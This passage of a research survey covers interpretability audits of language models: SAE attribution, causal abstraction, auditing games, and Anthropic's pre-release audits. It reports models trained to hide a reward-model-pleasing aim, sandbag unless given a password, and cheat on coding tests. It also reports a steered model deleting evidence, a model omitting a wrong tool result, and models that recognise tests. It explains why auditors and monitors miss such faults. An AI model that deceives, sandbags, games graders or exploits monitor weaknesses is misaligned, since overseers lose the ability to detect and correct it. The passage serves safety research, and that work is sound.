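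An auditor who had monitored all the "desperation" features would have spent much of their effort on ones that didn't affect this behaviour. The result doesn't show that the one effective feature causes blackmail without steering, because strong enough steering can produce behaviour that the model would otherwise never show. The researchers also interpreted the downstream features from those features' labels and examples, which could be wrong in the same ways, though a connection to many related features is less likely to mislead than a single label.

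### Activation and attribution

An auditor without a short list of candidates needs a way to search the whole dictionary. One method is to compare a badly behaved model with a well-behaved one and pick the features whose activity differs most. But a feature can become more active without causing the bad behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compared this method with one that estimates each feature's effect on what the model wrote.

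To measure the effect exactly, they could replace a feature's contribution with its average value and see how much less likely the model's response became. That would take a separate run for each of about two million features. Attribution estimates all of the effects from the gradient. For a feature with direction d, at one token of the prompt, it is

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the feature's activation, ā is its average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the response. The loss is lower when the response is more likely. The first factor measures how much each extra unit of activation helps to produce the response, and the second measures how much more active the feature is than usual.

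Suppose one feature is 10 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.01, so its attribution is 0.1. Another is only 2 units above its average, but each unit lowers the loss by 0.5, so its attribution is 1. Choosing by activity would put the first feature ahead, even though the second has ten times its attribution.

The researchers then computed attributions for a good and a bad response to the same prompt and subtracted one from the other. The activations on the prompt are the same for both responses, so only the gradients differ. A feature that contributes equally to both responses, perhaps because it helps the model write grammatical English, cancels out.

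They applied this to two models, using 35 pairs of responses for one that had become broadly misaligned after OpenAI fine-tuned it to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs for one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they steered with each of the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by difference in activation. More of the features chosen by attribution than by activation difference could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

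The researchers didn't find this surprising, since attribution is designed to estimate causal influence. But the activation method compared two models, while the attribution method compared two responses from one model, so some of attribution's advantage could come from the paired responses. Either way, an auditor with good and bad responses to the same prompts can use attribution to find influential features without a second model. The method needs bad responses to start from, so an auditor who hasn't yet seen any bad behaviour can't use it.

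The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. GPT-5 described the feature's top examples as long political arguments about subjects such as civic policy and ideological conflict. But when the researchers steered with it, GPT-5 described the model's responses as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". This raised misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other, more than steering with any other feature they tested. An auditor searching the dictionary for "misalignment" would probably have passed over a feature labelled "political argument".

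Attribution can also be wrong, because it assumes that the gradient stays about the same as the feature moves from its current value to its average. If the model's response is already nearly certain, the gradient may be close to zero even though removing the feature would have a large effect. For this reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing checked their candidates by steering.

### One feature, many effects

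A feature may have different effects in different prompts. Hoang and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-2B by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recording how the scores of all possible next words changed. If a feature had one consistent effect, these changes would all point in about the same direction.

Very few features had a consistent direction. Among 239 features that were active across tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only 3 did. Among features associated with the country a city is in, the counts for the three types of SAE tested were 5 out of 7,715, 14 out of 1,167 and 6 out of 1,750. The country features more often had effects confined to a few directions, whereas the effects of the copying features were mostly scattered.

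The copying features were still important. In one task, removing nine of them together reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. The copying features' effects probably varied because the words to be copied varied. A feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt has to promote "car" in another.

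A feature that helps a model deceive might promote different words each time, because each lie needs its own words. "Deception" could then be a good label for what the feature does, even though no list of promoted words would show it. So an auditor can't reject the label just because the promoted words are inconsistent. To test the label, the auditor needs a description of the model's computation that predicts a different outcome for each prompt.

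### Swapping one part of a calculation

Causal abstraction tests whether changing part of a description in human terms has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this test with what it means for part of a system to represent something. The part has to carry information about the thing, the system has to use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. Automatic labelling addresses only whether the part carries the information.

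To add two-digit numbers, children learn to add the ones digits, carry 1 if the total is more than 9, and then add the tens digits and the carry. If a language model adds the same way, some part of its activations should hold the carry.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 27 + 64 and 18 + 11 as an example. In the first sum, 7 + 4 is 11, so the ones digit is 1 and the carry is 1. The tens digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 91. In the second sum, 8 + 1 is 9, so the carry is 0. Replacing only the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second changes the tens digit to 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the answer to 81.

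To make the same change in the network, researchers run it on 18 + 11 and save the activation at one layer. They then run it on 27 + 64 up to that layer, replace only the part of the activation that they think holds the carry with the same part of the saved one, and let the network finish. This is called an interchange intervention. If the description is right, the network should answer 81 instead of 91. It is unlikely to give that wrong answer unless the change has affected the tens digit as predicted. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of sums and report how often the network's answer matches the prediction.

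The part that holds the carry probably won't be a single neuron, so researchers usually have to search for it. They train a reversible map φ that turns the activation into a new list of numbers, one or more of which should hold the carry. They swap those numbers, apply φ in reverse and continue the run. Training adjusts φ to make the network's answers match the predictions as often as possible.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had to decide whether two pairs of objects were both matching or both mismatched. The natural description is that it checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that did these two steps, but the description fitted once they allowed a simple map, a rotation of the activation space.

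### When almost any description passes

The map φ can be too powerful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible map, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm matches any network that gets the right answers. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations. A complicated enough map can then work out the input from the activation, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network only has to produce the output, because the map has already done the calculation.

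This also happened in experiments, even with networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to work out that John gave the book to Mary, and the description being tested was that the model tracks the order of the names. With a powerful map, language models with random weights matched this description 100% of the time, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

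An auditor who allows any map could find a mechanism that isn't there, so one reply is to restrict the map. Geiger and colleagues define what it means to implement a computation only relative to a suitable class of maps, and argue that generalisation and prediction should guide these choices. Many researchers allow only linear maps, on the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. In the experiments on names, linear maps matched the description better as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But any restriction builds in an assumption about how the model stores information. Some information may be stored nonlinearly, so an auditor who allows only linear maps could miss a real mechanism.

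Another reply is to test the map on new cases. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data and have it work elsewhere. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on prompts with some names and tested it on prompts with different names, it failed. This check is useful, but it depends heavily on how much the new cases differ from the old ones, since random networks had passed on new prompts that used familiar names.

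*Parasite Features*, which shares some authors with the 2025 paper, makes the first reply less reassuring, because even a linear map can connect two things that the network keeps separate. Suppose that one number in the activation, c, is +1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, but later layers ignore it. Another number, t, is normally 0, and later layers add 10t to the answer for some unrelated reason. The network never uses c to add. Now let φ replace c and t with

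p = c and q = t − c/2

For 27 + 64, p is 1 and q is −1/2. For 18 + 11, p is −1. If we swap in p = −1 and leave q alone, then converting back gives

t = q + p/2 = −1/2 − 1/2 = −1

The network subtracts 10 and answers 81, as the description predicts. Swapping in a carry where there was none adds 10, and swapping between two sums with the same carry changes nothing. The description correctly predicts the result of every such test, even though the network doesn't carry.

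Something like this seems to happen in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry in addition. The researchers allowed a slightly more flexible linear map, and their interventions then changed the tens digit as predicted. But the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly seemed to need them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers found a similar false match for a rule nobody would expect a model to follow, in which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one.

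Passing the test also may not show which part of the network represents which variable in the description. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the network and the description can agree under all the corresponding interventions while this remains unsettled. An auditor who wants to monitor a particular direction also needs to know which variable it represents.

Interchange interventions can still be useful despite these problems. Researchers can test any feature further by removing it and checking whether the behavior it supposedly explains changes. The carry example failed this test, because removing the supposed carry barely affected addition. Researchers can also compare the results with those from random networks, and try the map on kinds of prompts that weren't used to fit it. A description that passes all these tests has much better support than a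 label with only a high score.

The first difficulty with deception is writing the description. With addition, anyone can work out in advance that the answer after the swap should be 81. Before running the test, an auditor who thinks a feature represents "the user will believe this" has to specify what the model would say in each of many conversations if that changed. If they decide afterwards whether the new response looks less deceptive, they are again judging whether an explanation is plausible.

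## Audits of models with a planted fault

To check a prediction about what a deceptive model would say, researchers need a model they already know is deceptive. They can make one by training a model to deceive. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

When an ordinary audit finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is clean or the auditors missed something. In an auditing game, researchers plant the fault themselves, so they can count how often auditors find it. They can also repeat the audit with different tools to see which ones help.

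### A model that plays to its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known game of this kind in March 2025. The fault they planted involved reward models, the networks that developers use to score a language model's responses during training. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a review of that month's research, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, so it seems to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it to hide this aim.

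Four teams investigated the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find the aim despite much effort.

Two of the successful teams also had SAEs, and quickly found features related to reward-model bias. The third team, working without SAEs, wrote the opening of the model's reply as if the model were making private notes about what not to mention, then let the model continue.

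It's hard to tell from this how much the SAEs contributed, because the teams that had them also had the training data, and one team succeeded without SAEs. Researchers who already knew what the fault was later compared eight techniques. Analysing the data and examining SAE features worked best, but keyword searches of the data, unlike SAEs, only helped someone who knew which words to try. Another technique needed no access to the model's internals. The model had learned not to reveal the fault when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes did so when researchers made it write the user's next message.

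### Where an SAE gets its concept

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which start afresh on every run. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

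If the runs were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43). So if the outer agent combined more than four runs, it must sometimes have received the right answer and chosen another. The 13% success rate may also overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent.

Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to winning. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents about reward models, but failed with an SAE trained on text that left those documents out.

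We would expect this if SAEs tend to omit concepts that are rare in their training text. The successful SAE may also have been mostly an elaborate way of searching for documents that describe the fault. A developer can always train an SAE on its own model's data, but this may not help if no document describes the fault. A model could develop a bad aim from the combination of many documents, none of which states it.

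*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a better result for SAEs, also under favourable conditions. Researchers planted three objectives in models from the Mistral and Qwen families, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. From each activation, they subtracted the part that a dictionary built from other models could account for, then trained an SAE on the remainder. They ranked the new features by how well they separated transcripts showing the planted behaviour from ordinary ones. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. For the mousse objective, the passages that activated this feature most strongly recommended the dessert by name. But the planted behaviour was visible in the transcripts, so an auditor could have noticed the mousse by reading them.

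### The same model with a natural language autoencoder

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs, which translate activations into text, could do better on the Marks model. They trained an NLA and a new SAE on generic text that didn't contain the invented documents. The auditing agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it hadn't learned about the original game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. To win, a report had to establish that the Marks model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Listing the habits wasn't enough.

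Agents with an NLA could succeed without any training data. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers also tried the NLA themselves on nine prompts, and its output sometimes included the name of the fictional Oxford study from the invented documents.

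SAEs did not reliably help, whichever tools they were combined with. They produced features for single quirks, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the quirks. A chocolate feature may be a good unit of the model's computation, and its label may be accurate. But the safety problem is that the model adds chocolate to please a grader and hides the reason, and an auditor who reports only that the model likes chocolate has missed it. The same aim could do real harm, because the model was also biased against telling users to see a doctor.

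How much the NLA helped depended on what else the agent could search. Agents with access only to the pretraining text, which included the invented documents, searched for terms like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA gave these agents no benefit and was almost a distraction. Agents did worse when they could also search the data from later training, because they seemed to assume that the fault must come from the later stages and mostly looked there. In that setting, the NLA did improve their success rate. It didn't significantly increase the number of quirks they found in any setting, so it mainly helped them explain quirks they had already seen.

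This win needs a cautious reading because the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the invented documents. Some of its text may have come from those weights and not from the activation it was describing. That matters if an auditor wants to claim that the model was thinking about reward models at that moment, though it may not if they only want to find the fault. Giving the same NLA activations from a model without the fault would help to show where the text came from.

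The researchers also had a good idea of where to look. They trained the NLA and the SAE at a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train NLAs at several layers, since those trained at a later layer missed the general concept.

The success rates aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the agent and the grading were both different. The researchers thought the earlier grader had given too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to its instructions. They then adjusted the instructions until the grader's marks matched their own on 22 reports. The correction seems sensible, but it probably favours any tool that reads activations.

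### Looking for tell-tale words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested the J-lens on the same faulty model. The J-lens lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that they compared the faulty model with a version that lacked the planted aim. Some prompts were unrelated to the biases, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. Others involved one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, or asked the model about itself.

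The researchers checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 words at the start of each reply. In the faulty model, these words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, and most often when a prompt touched on a bias. In the other model, neither word appeared for any prompt. The logit lens, an older method that doesn't correct for changes in how a model represents things from layer to layer, showed neither word, even in the faulty model.

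This result is very clear, especially for the multiplication, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. Most of the other top words were ones we'd expect from any chatbot, such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and an auditor would have to realise that "reward" and "bias" didn't belong with them. Comparing the model with a version without the planted fault would make this much easier, but an auditor may not have one.

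The researchers also tested a model that cheats on coding tasks, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had built in an earlier study. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained it first on invented documents describing particular ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. The researchers compared versions saved after each of these stages with a clean one.

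On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten words. The signal was clearest when they forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the activation at that word. For a request to write a credit-card number checker, the clean model's top words included "code" and "request". The other three versions had words such as "fake", "fraud" and "deliberately", though nothing in the request suggested deceit. No version showed a signal on prompts that weren't about coding, which fits a fault that only affects coding.

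The suspicious words were already common in the version trained only on the documents. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training then reduced them somewhat. So the lens may partly detect what text a model was trained on, as well as what the model tends to do. An auditor who saw these words would need other evidence to tell a model that cheats from one that was only trained on a lot of text about cheating.

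### Fifty-six faulty models

A tool that works on one or two famous models may not work on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another makes up citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

All 56 models started from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained half of them on conversations in which the assistant showed a planted behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess to it. Half of each group learned only from example replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the other half were also penalised for confessing. Each behaviour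 therefore has four models, which differ only in how they learned it and how they learned to hide it.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and the researchers usually gave it one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 set-ups. The table gives the results they reported for all 56 models together.

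| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
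| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the chosen technique and returns all the results. The three best tools all needed this helper, and none of them reads the audited model's activations.

Tools that read or changed activations did worse. The best of these were activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and steering with a direction taken from prompts that tended to produce confessions. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

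The effect of these tools also depended heavily on how the model had been trained. With the milder training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they reduced the success rate by three or four percentage points.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat and in 8 when it also had an SAE. The SAE showed features labelled as AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the tools that don't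 read activations.

The test wasn't very favourable to SAEs. The researchers used public SAEs that Goodfire had made for the original Llama, so the planted behaviour couldn't have shaped their features. The same was true of the SAE that failed in Bricken's game. The tool's output also covered only 50 generic prompts, and a feature for Russian interests would probably have stayed inactive unless one of them raised the subject. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using a ready-made SAE than against SAEs in general.

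### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Several tools gave the agent good evidence without improving its answers, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text without a helper, it never did.

Sometimes the tool distracted the agent. Models that the researchers steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with plain chat. But it found the models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. The agent tended to rely on the summaries and asked the model far fewer questions of its own.

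The agent could also fail to work out which fault a feature pointed to, even when the feature was relevant and correctly labelled. One planted behaviour was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE had a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. An auditor who already suspected this kind of cheating might have seen the connection, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed it.

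Tests of a tool on its own don't reveal this problem. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on models with secrets. For each kind of secret, they wrote two questions by hand, used separate prompts to choose the better one, and marked the oracle's answers. This measures whether a tool can produce the evidence when someone asks the right question. In *AuditBench*, the agent had to work out the behaviour for itself, which is closer to a real audit.

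Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable agent might get more out of the same tools. A better agent would probably improve results with SAEs more than with most tools, because SAE output takes more interpretation. But *AuditBench* can't show whether a tool causes false alarms, because all of its models have a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. False alarms matter in a real audit because a regulator would have little use for a report that listed ten suspicions about every model, at least nine of them wrong.

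### A game with innocent models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game they ran with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. False alarms mattered a lot in this game. A model is sandbagging if it hides what it can do by performing badly on a test. A red team made five models. Two of them performed worse than they could on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had trained them to have distracting habits, which could include using double negatives or switching between languages.

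A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging. To win, the team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every other model. A referee also scored how legible the team's evidence was, and every accusation needed at least 4 out of 7.

The blue team lost badly, judging only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models, despite spending up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, Cedar, on many tests, but the distracting habits also triggered them. The team found the probe scores hard to interpret and didn't know how far to trust them.

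In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could also train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, and the team still got only two of the five right. It missed Oak, which sandbagged only on a cybersecurity test, because training Oak on other tests hadn't restored the hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, because removing it is easier than detecting it. This training doesn't require finding a feature for sandbagging.

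The blue team didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, researchers who knew the answers tried Goodfire's public SAEs on the two sandbaggers. Some of the most active features had suspicious labels about programming errors, hedging and refusals. Such labels were more common than in the original Llama, whose top features were more often about mathematics and step-by-step reasoning.

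Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether this would have helped. One feature, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active when Cedar took tests than when it chatted normally. But it wasn't among the most active features, so the blue team might never have noticed it. It was also less active in Cedar's ordinary chat than in the original Llama's. Cedar's scores on tests only stood out after the researchers corrected for this difference, which the blue team couldn't have done because it didn't have the original model. The feature's activity was also a poor guide to how much Cedar was sandbagging on a given test.

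Suspicious labels can also appear in a model without a planted fault. In the original Llama, the most active feature during tests was labelled as explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not openly refused anything. The blue team could easily have taken this as evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future audits suppress or amplify suspicious features to see whether performance changes, which would be much better evidence than a label.

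Even a perfect dictionary of Cedar's features might not have contained a good one for sandbagging. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's word probabilities, and a model can learn to do this without representing itself as underperforming. Taylor and colleagues suspect that methods for looking inside a model would work better on one that understood what it was doing.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

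The main objection to auditing games is that developers don't usually train faults into their models on purpose. Researchers plant a fault by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may change only a small and readable part of what it represents. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier work in which an AI agent could infer what a model had been fine-tuned on by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. A natural fault that developed gradually over long training might be much more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the same objection and says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with natural ones.

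*AuditBench* provides good evidence that the training method matters, because it planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On that harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Most of the tools would have looked useful if they had been tested only on the easier group.

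The NLA and J-lens results are less impressive because both tools produce words, and researchers had tested them on models that learned about their faults from documents. The Marks model was trained on documents that discussed reward-model biases at length, which gave it verbal descriptions of its own behavior. A model that learned to please its grader only because this earned higher rewards might never have formed a verbal description of that aim. Its NLA might then describe the chocolate and the missing advice about doctors without mentioning what connects them.

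Taylor and colleagues think their planted sandbaggers may have been harder to catch than accidental ones, because the red team trained them directly to sandbag and designed them to fool auditors. A model that started sandbagging by itself might have to reason about when to do it, which could leave traces in its written thoughts or activations. But it might also adapt to what the auditors were doing, whereas Cedar and Oak could only do what the red team had trained them to do.

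## Audits of deployed models and investigations of real incidents

When a company audits a model before release, nobody has planted a fault in it, so the auditors have no known answer to compare their findings with. The credibility of a published case therefore depends mostly on how the researchers checked their findings.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recognising a test

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to use mechanistic interpretability. In many of the tests for misconduct, the model wrote that the situation looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved in those cases. Its good results could therefore have come partly from recognising tests.

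The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They confirmed that the SAE also worked on other saved versions, then compared an early version with the final model. For each of several sets of prompts, they ranked the features by how much their average activity had grown between the two.

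Several features related to fakery were among the ten whose activity had grown most on tests for misconduct. One was active on false statements and invented terms, and promoted words such as "fake" and "fraud". Others were active on fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. One of the tests used honeypots, invented situations that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In that test, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the features couldn't have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

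The researchers also had to be selective in reading the rankings. "Fake or suspicious content" came first on the honeypots, but the top ten also included features for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in a data format. On a test about financial crime, the feature that had grown most was for sexual roleplay. An automated system wrote most of the labels, but people labeled the four features that the researchers considered most relevant. Readers can check those labels only against a few example texts and promoted words.

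To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the original four. The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". The table compares the normal model with versions with one direction suppressed.

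| Test | Normal model mentions a test | Normal model misbehaves | Model misbehaves with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | 0% to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing ten random SAE features just as strongly had a smaller effect and never led to misconduct. This control matters because any strong enough disturbance might make a model behave badly. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without any steering, so Sonnet 4.5 still did better.

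In one honeypot, the model worked for a company that had been improperly sharing techniques with students, and it could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for "testing", it deleted the files, so unspoken awareness of the test may have contributed to the refusal. But the model also deleted the files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. The steering may just have made it less thoughtful.

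A direction could also combine awareness of tests with something like ethical caution. Anthropic considered this less likely because neither the paired prompts nor the features' examples were about good or bad behaviour. That argument is reasonable for the paired prompts, but for the SAE features it relies on examples of when they are active, which are a poor guide to what features do. The sabotage result also comes from very few cases, one or a few out of 50. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would show no misconduct in 50 prompts about 22% of the time, so the differences between directions may be due to chance.

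The researchers also tested whether the features mattered without any steering. They took 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model, which mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. So recognising tests seems to have influenced the model's behaviour somewhat, but these features explain little of that behaviour.

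In longer audits, where another model invented the scenarios, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which the SAE had found without anyone choosing a concept. The other was the difference between "fictional" and "real", which researchers had built from a concept they already had in mind. With the SAE feature suppressed, a model managing a mine kept maximising production after learning that the mine's waste was poisoning people downstream. The normal model identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part.

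Anthropic released the model and chose the level of safeguards based on tests for dangerous capabilities rather than the features. The interpretability work led to a recommendation for more realistic tests. It also gave the company some reassurance, since suppressing these directions never made the final model behave worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic warned against assuming that the model was strategically hiding bad intentions, because recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles.

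### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with NLAs during the pre-release audit. In one case, the model answered in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, but the word probably didn't cause the switch. The NLA's text referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

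The researchers then counted how often each language was mentioned in the NLA's output for five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This check mattered because an NLA producing language names at random should have produced the wrong ones too.

The model seemed to focus heavily on faint signs of the user's first language, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data, perhaps that someone had translated foreign prompts into English and left the answers in the original languages. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the prompt's original language. The researchers later found examples like this. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test, but it is impressive that the NLA's text led to a specific and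 correct prediction about the data.

NLAs also helped the team trace a fault they called answer thrashing to the training data. The model repeatedly gave a wrong answer to a maths problem even though its working kept producing the right one (for example, it answered 48 when its working gave 24). The NLA's contribution was less surprising in this case because the researchers had already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

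In another case, automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. In the system prompt, they told the model that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but that it should report results accurately. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the calculator had returned 492.

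The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. To test this, the researchers built an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the answer, but the first had more influence. These labels are easy to check, and the graph was good evidence of where the answer came from.

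It was less informative about whether the model intended to deceive the user. The NLA's text had also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. This conclusion depends on the token at which a few words appeared in the NLA's text. The graph couldn't confirm it because neither of its two main features was about honesty. The auditor also has to decide whether leaving out a wrong tool result counts as deception when the answer is right.

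### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't mention

Opus 4.6 also took the test in which a model can blackmail an engineer over an affair. It declined and did not mention a test, but the NLA's text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measurements changed as expected when a situation became more or less like a test.

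For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an NLA description for each. A grading model counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. It mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

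The 5% threshold came from a comparison with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% rate as roughly the noise level. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score just above 5% would be weak evidence that an evaluation differs from real use.

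Counting a transcript as aware because of one description also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flags a fraction r of descriptions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a transcript is

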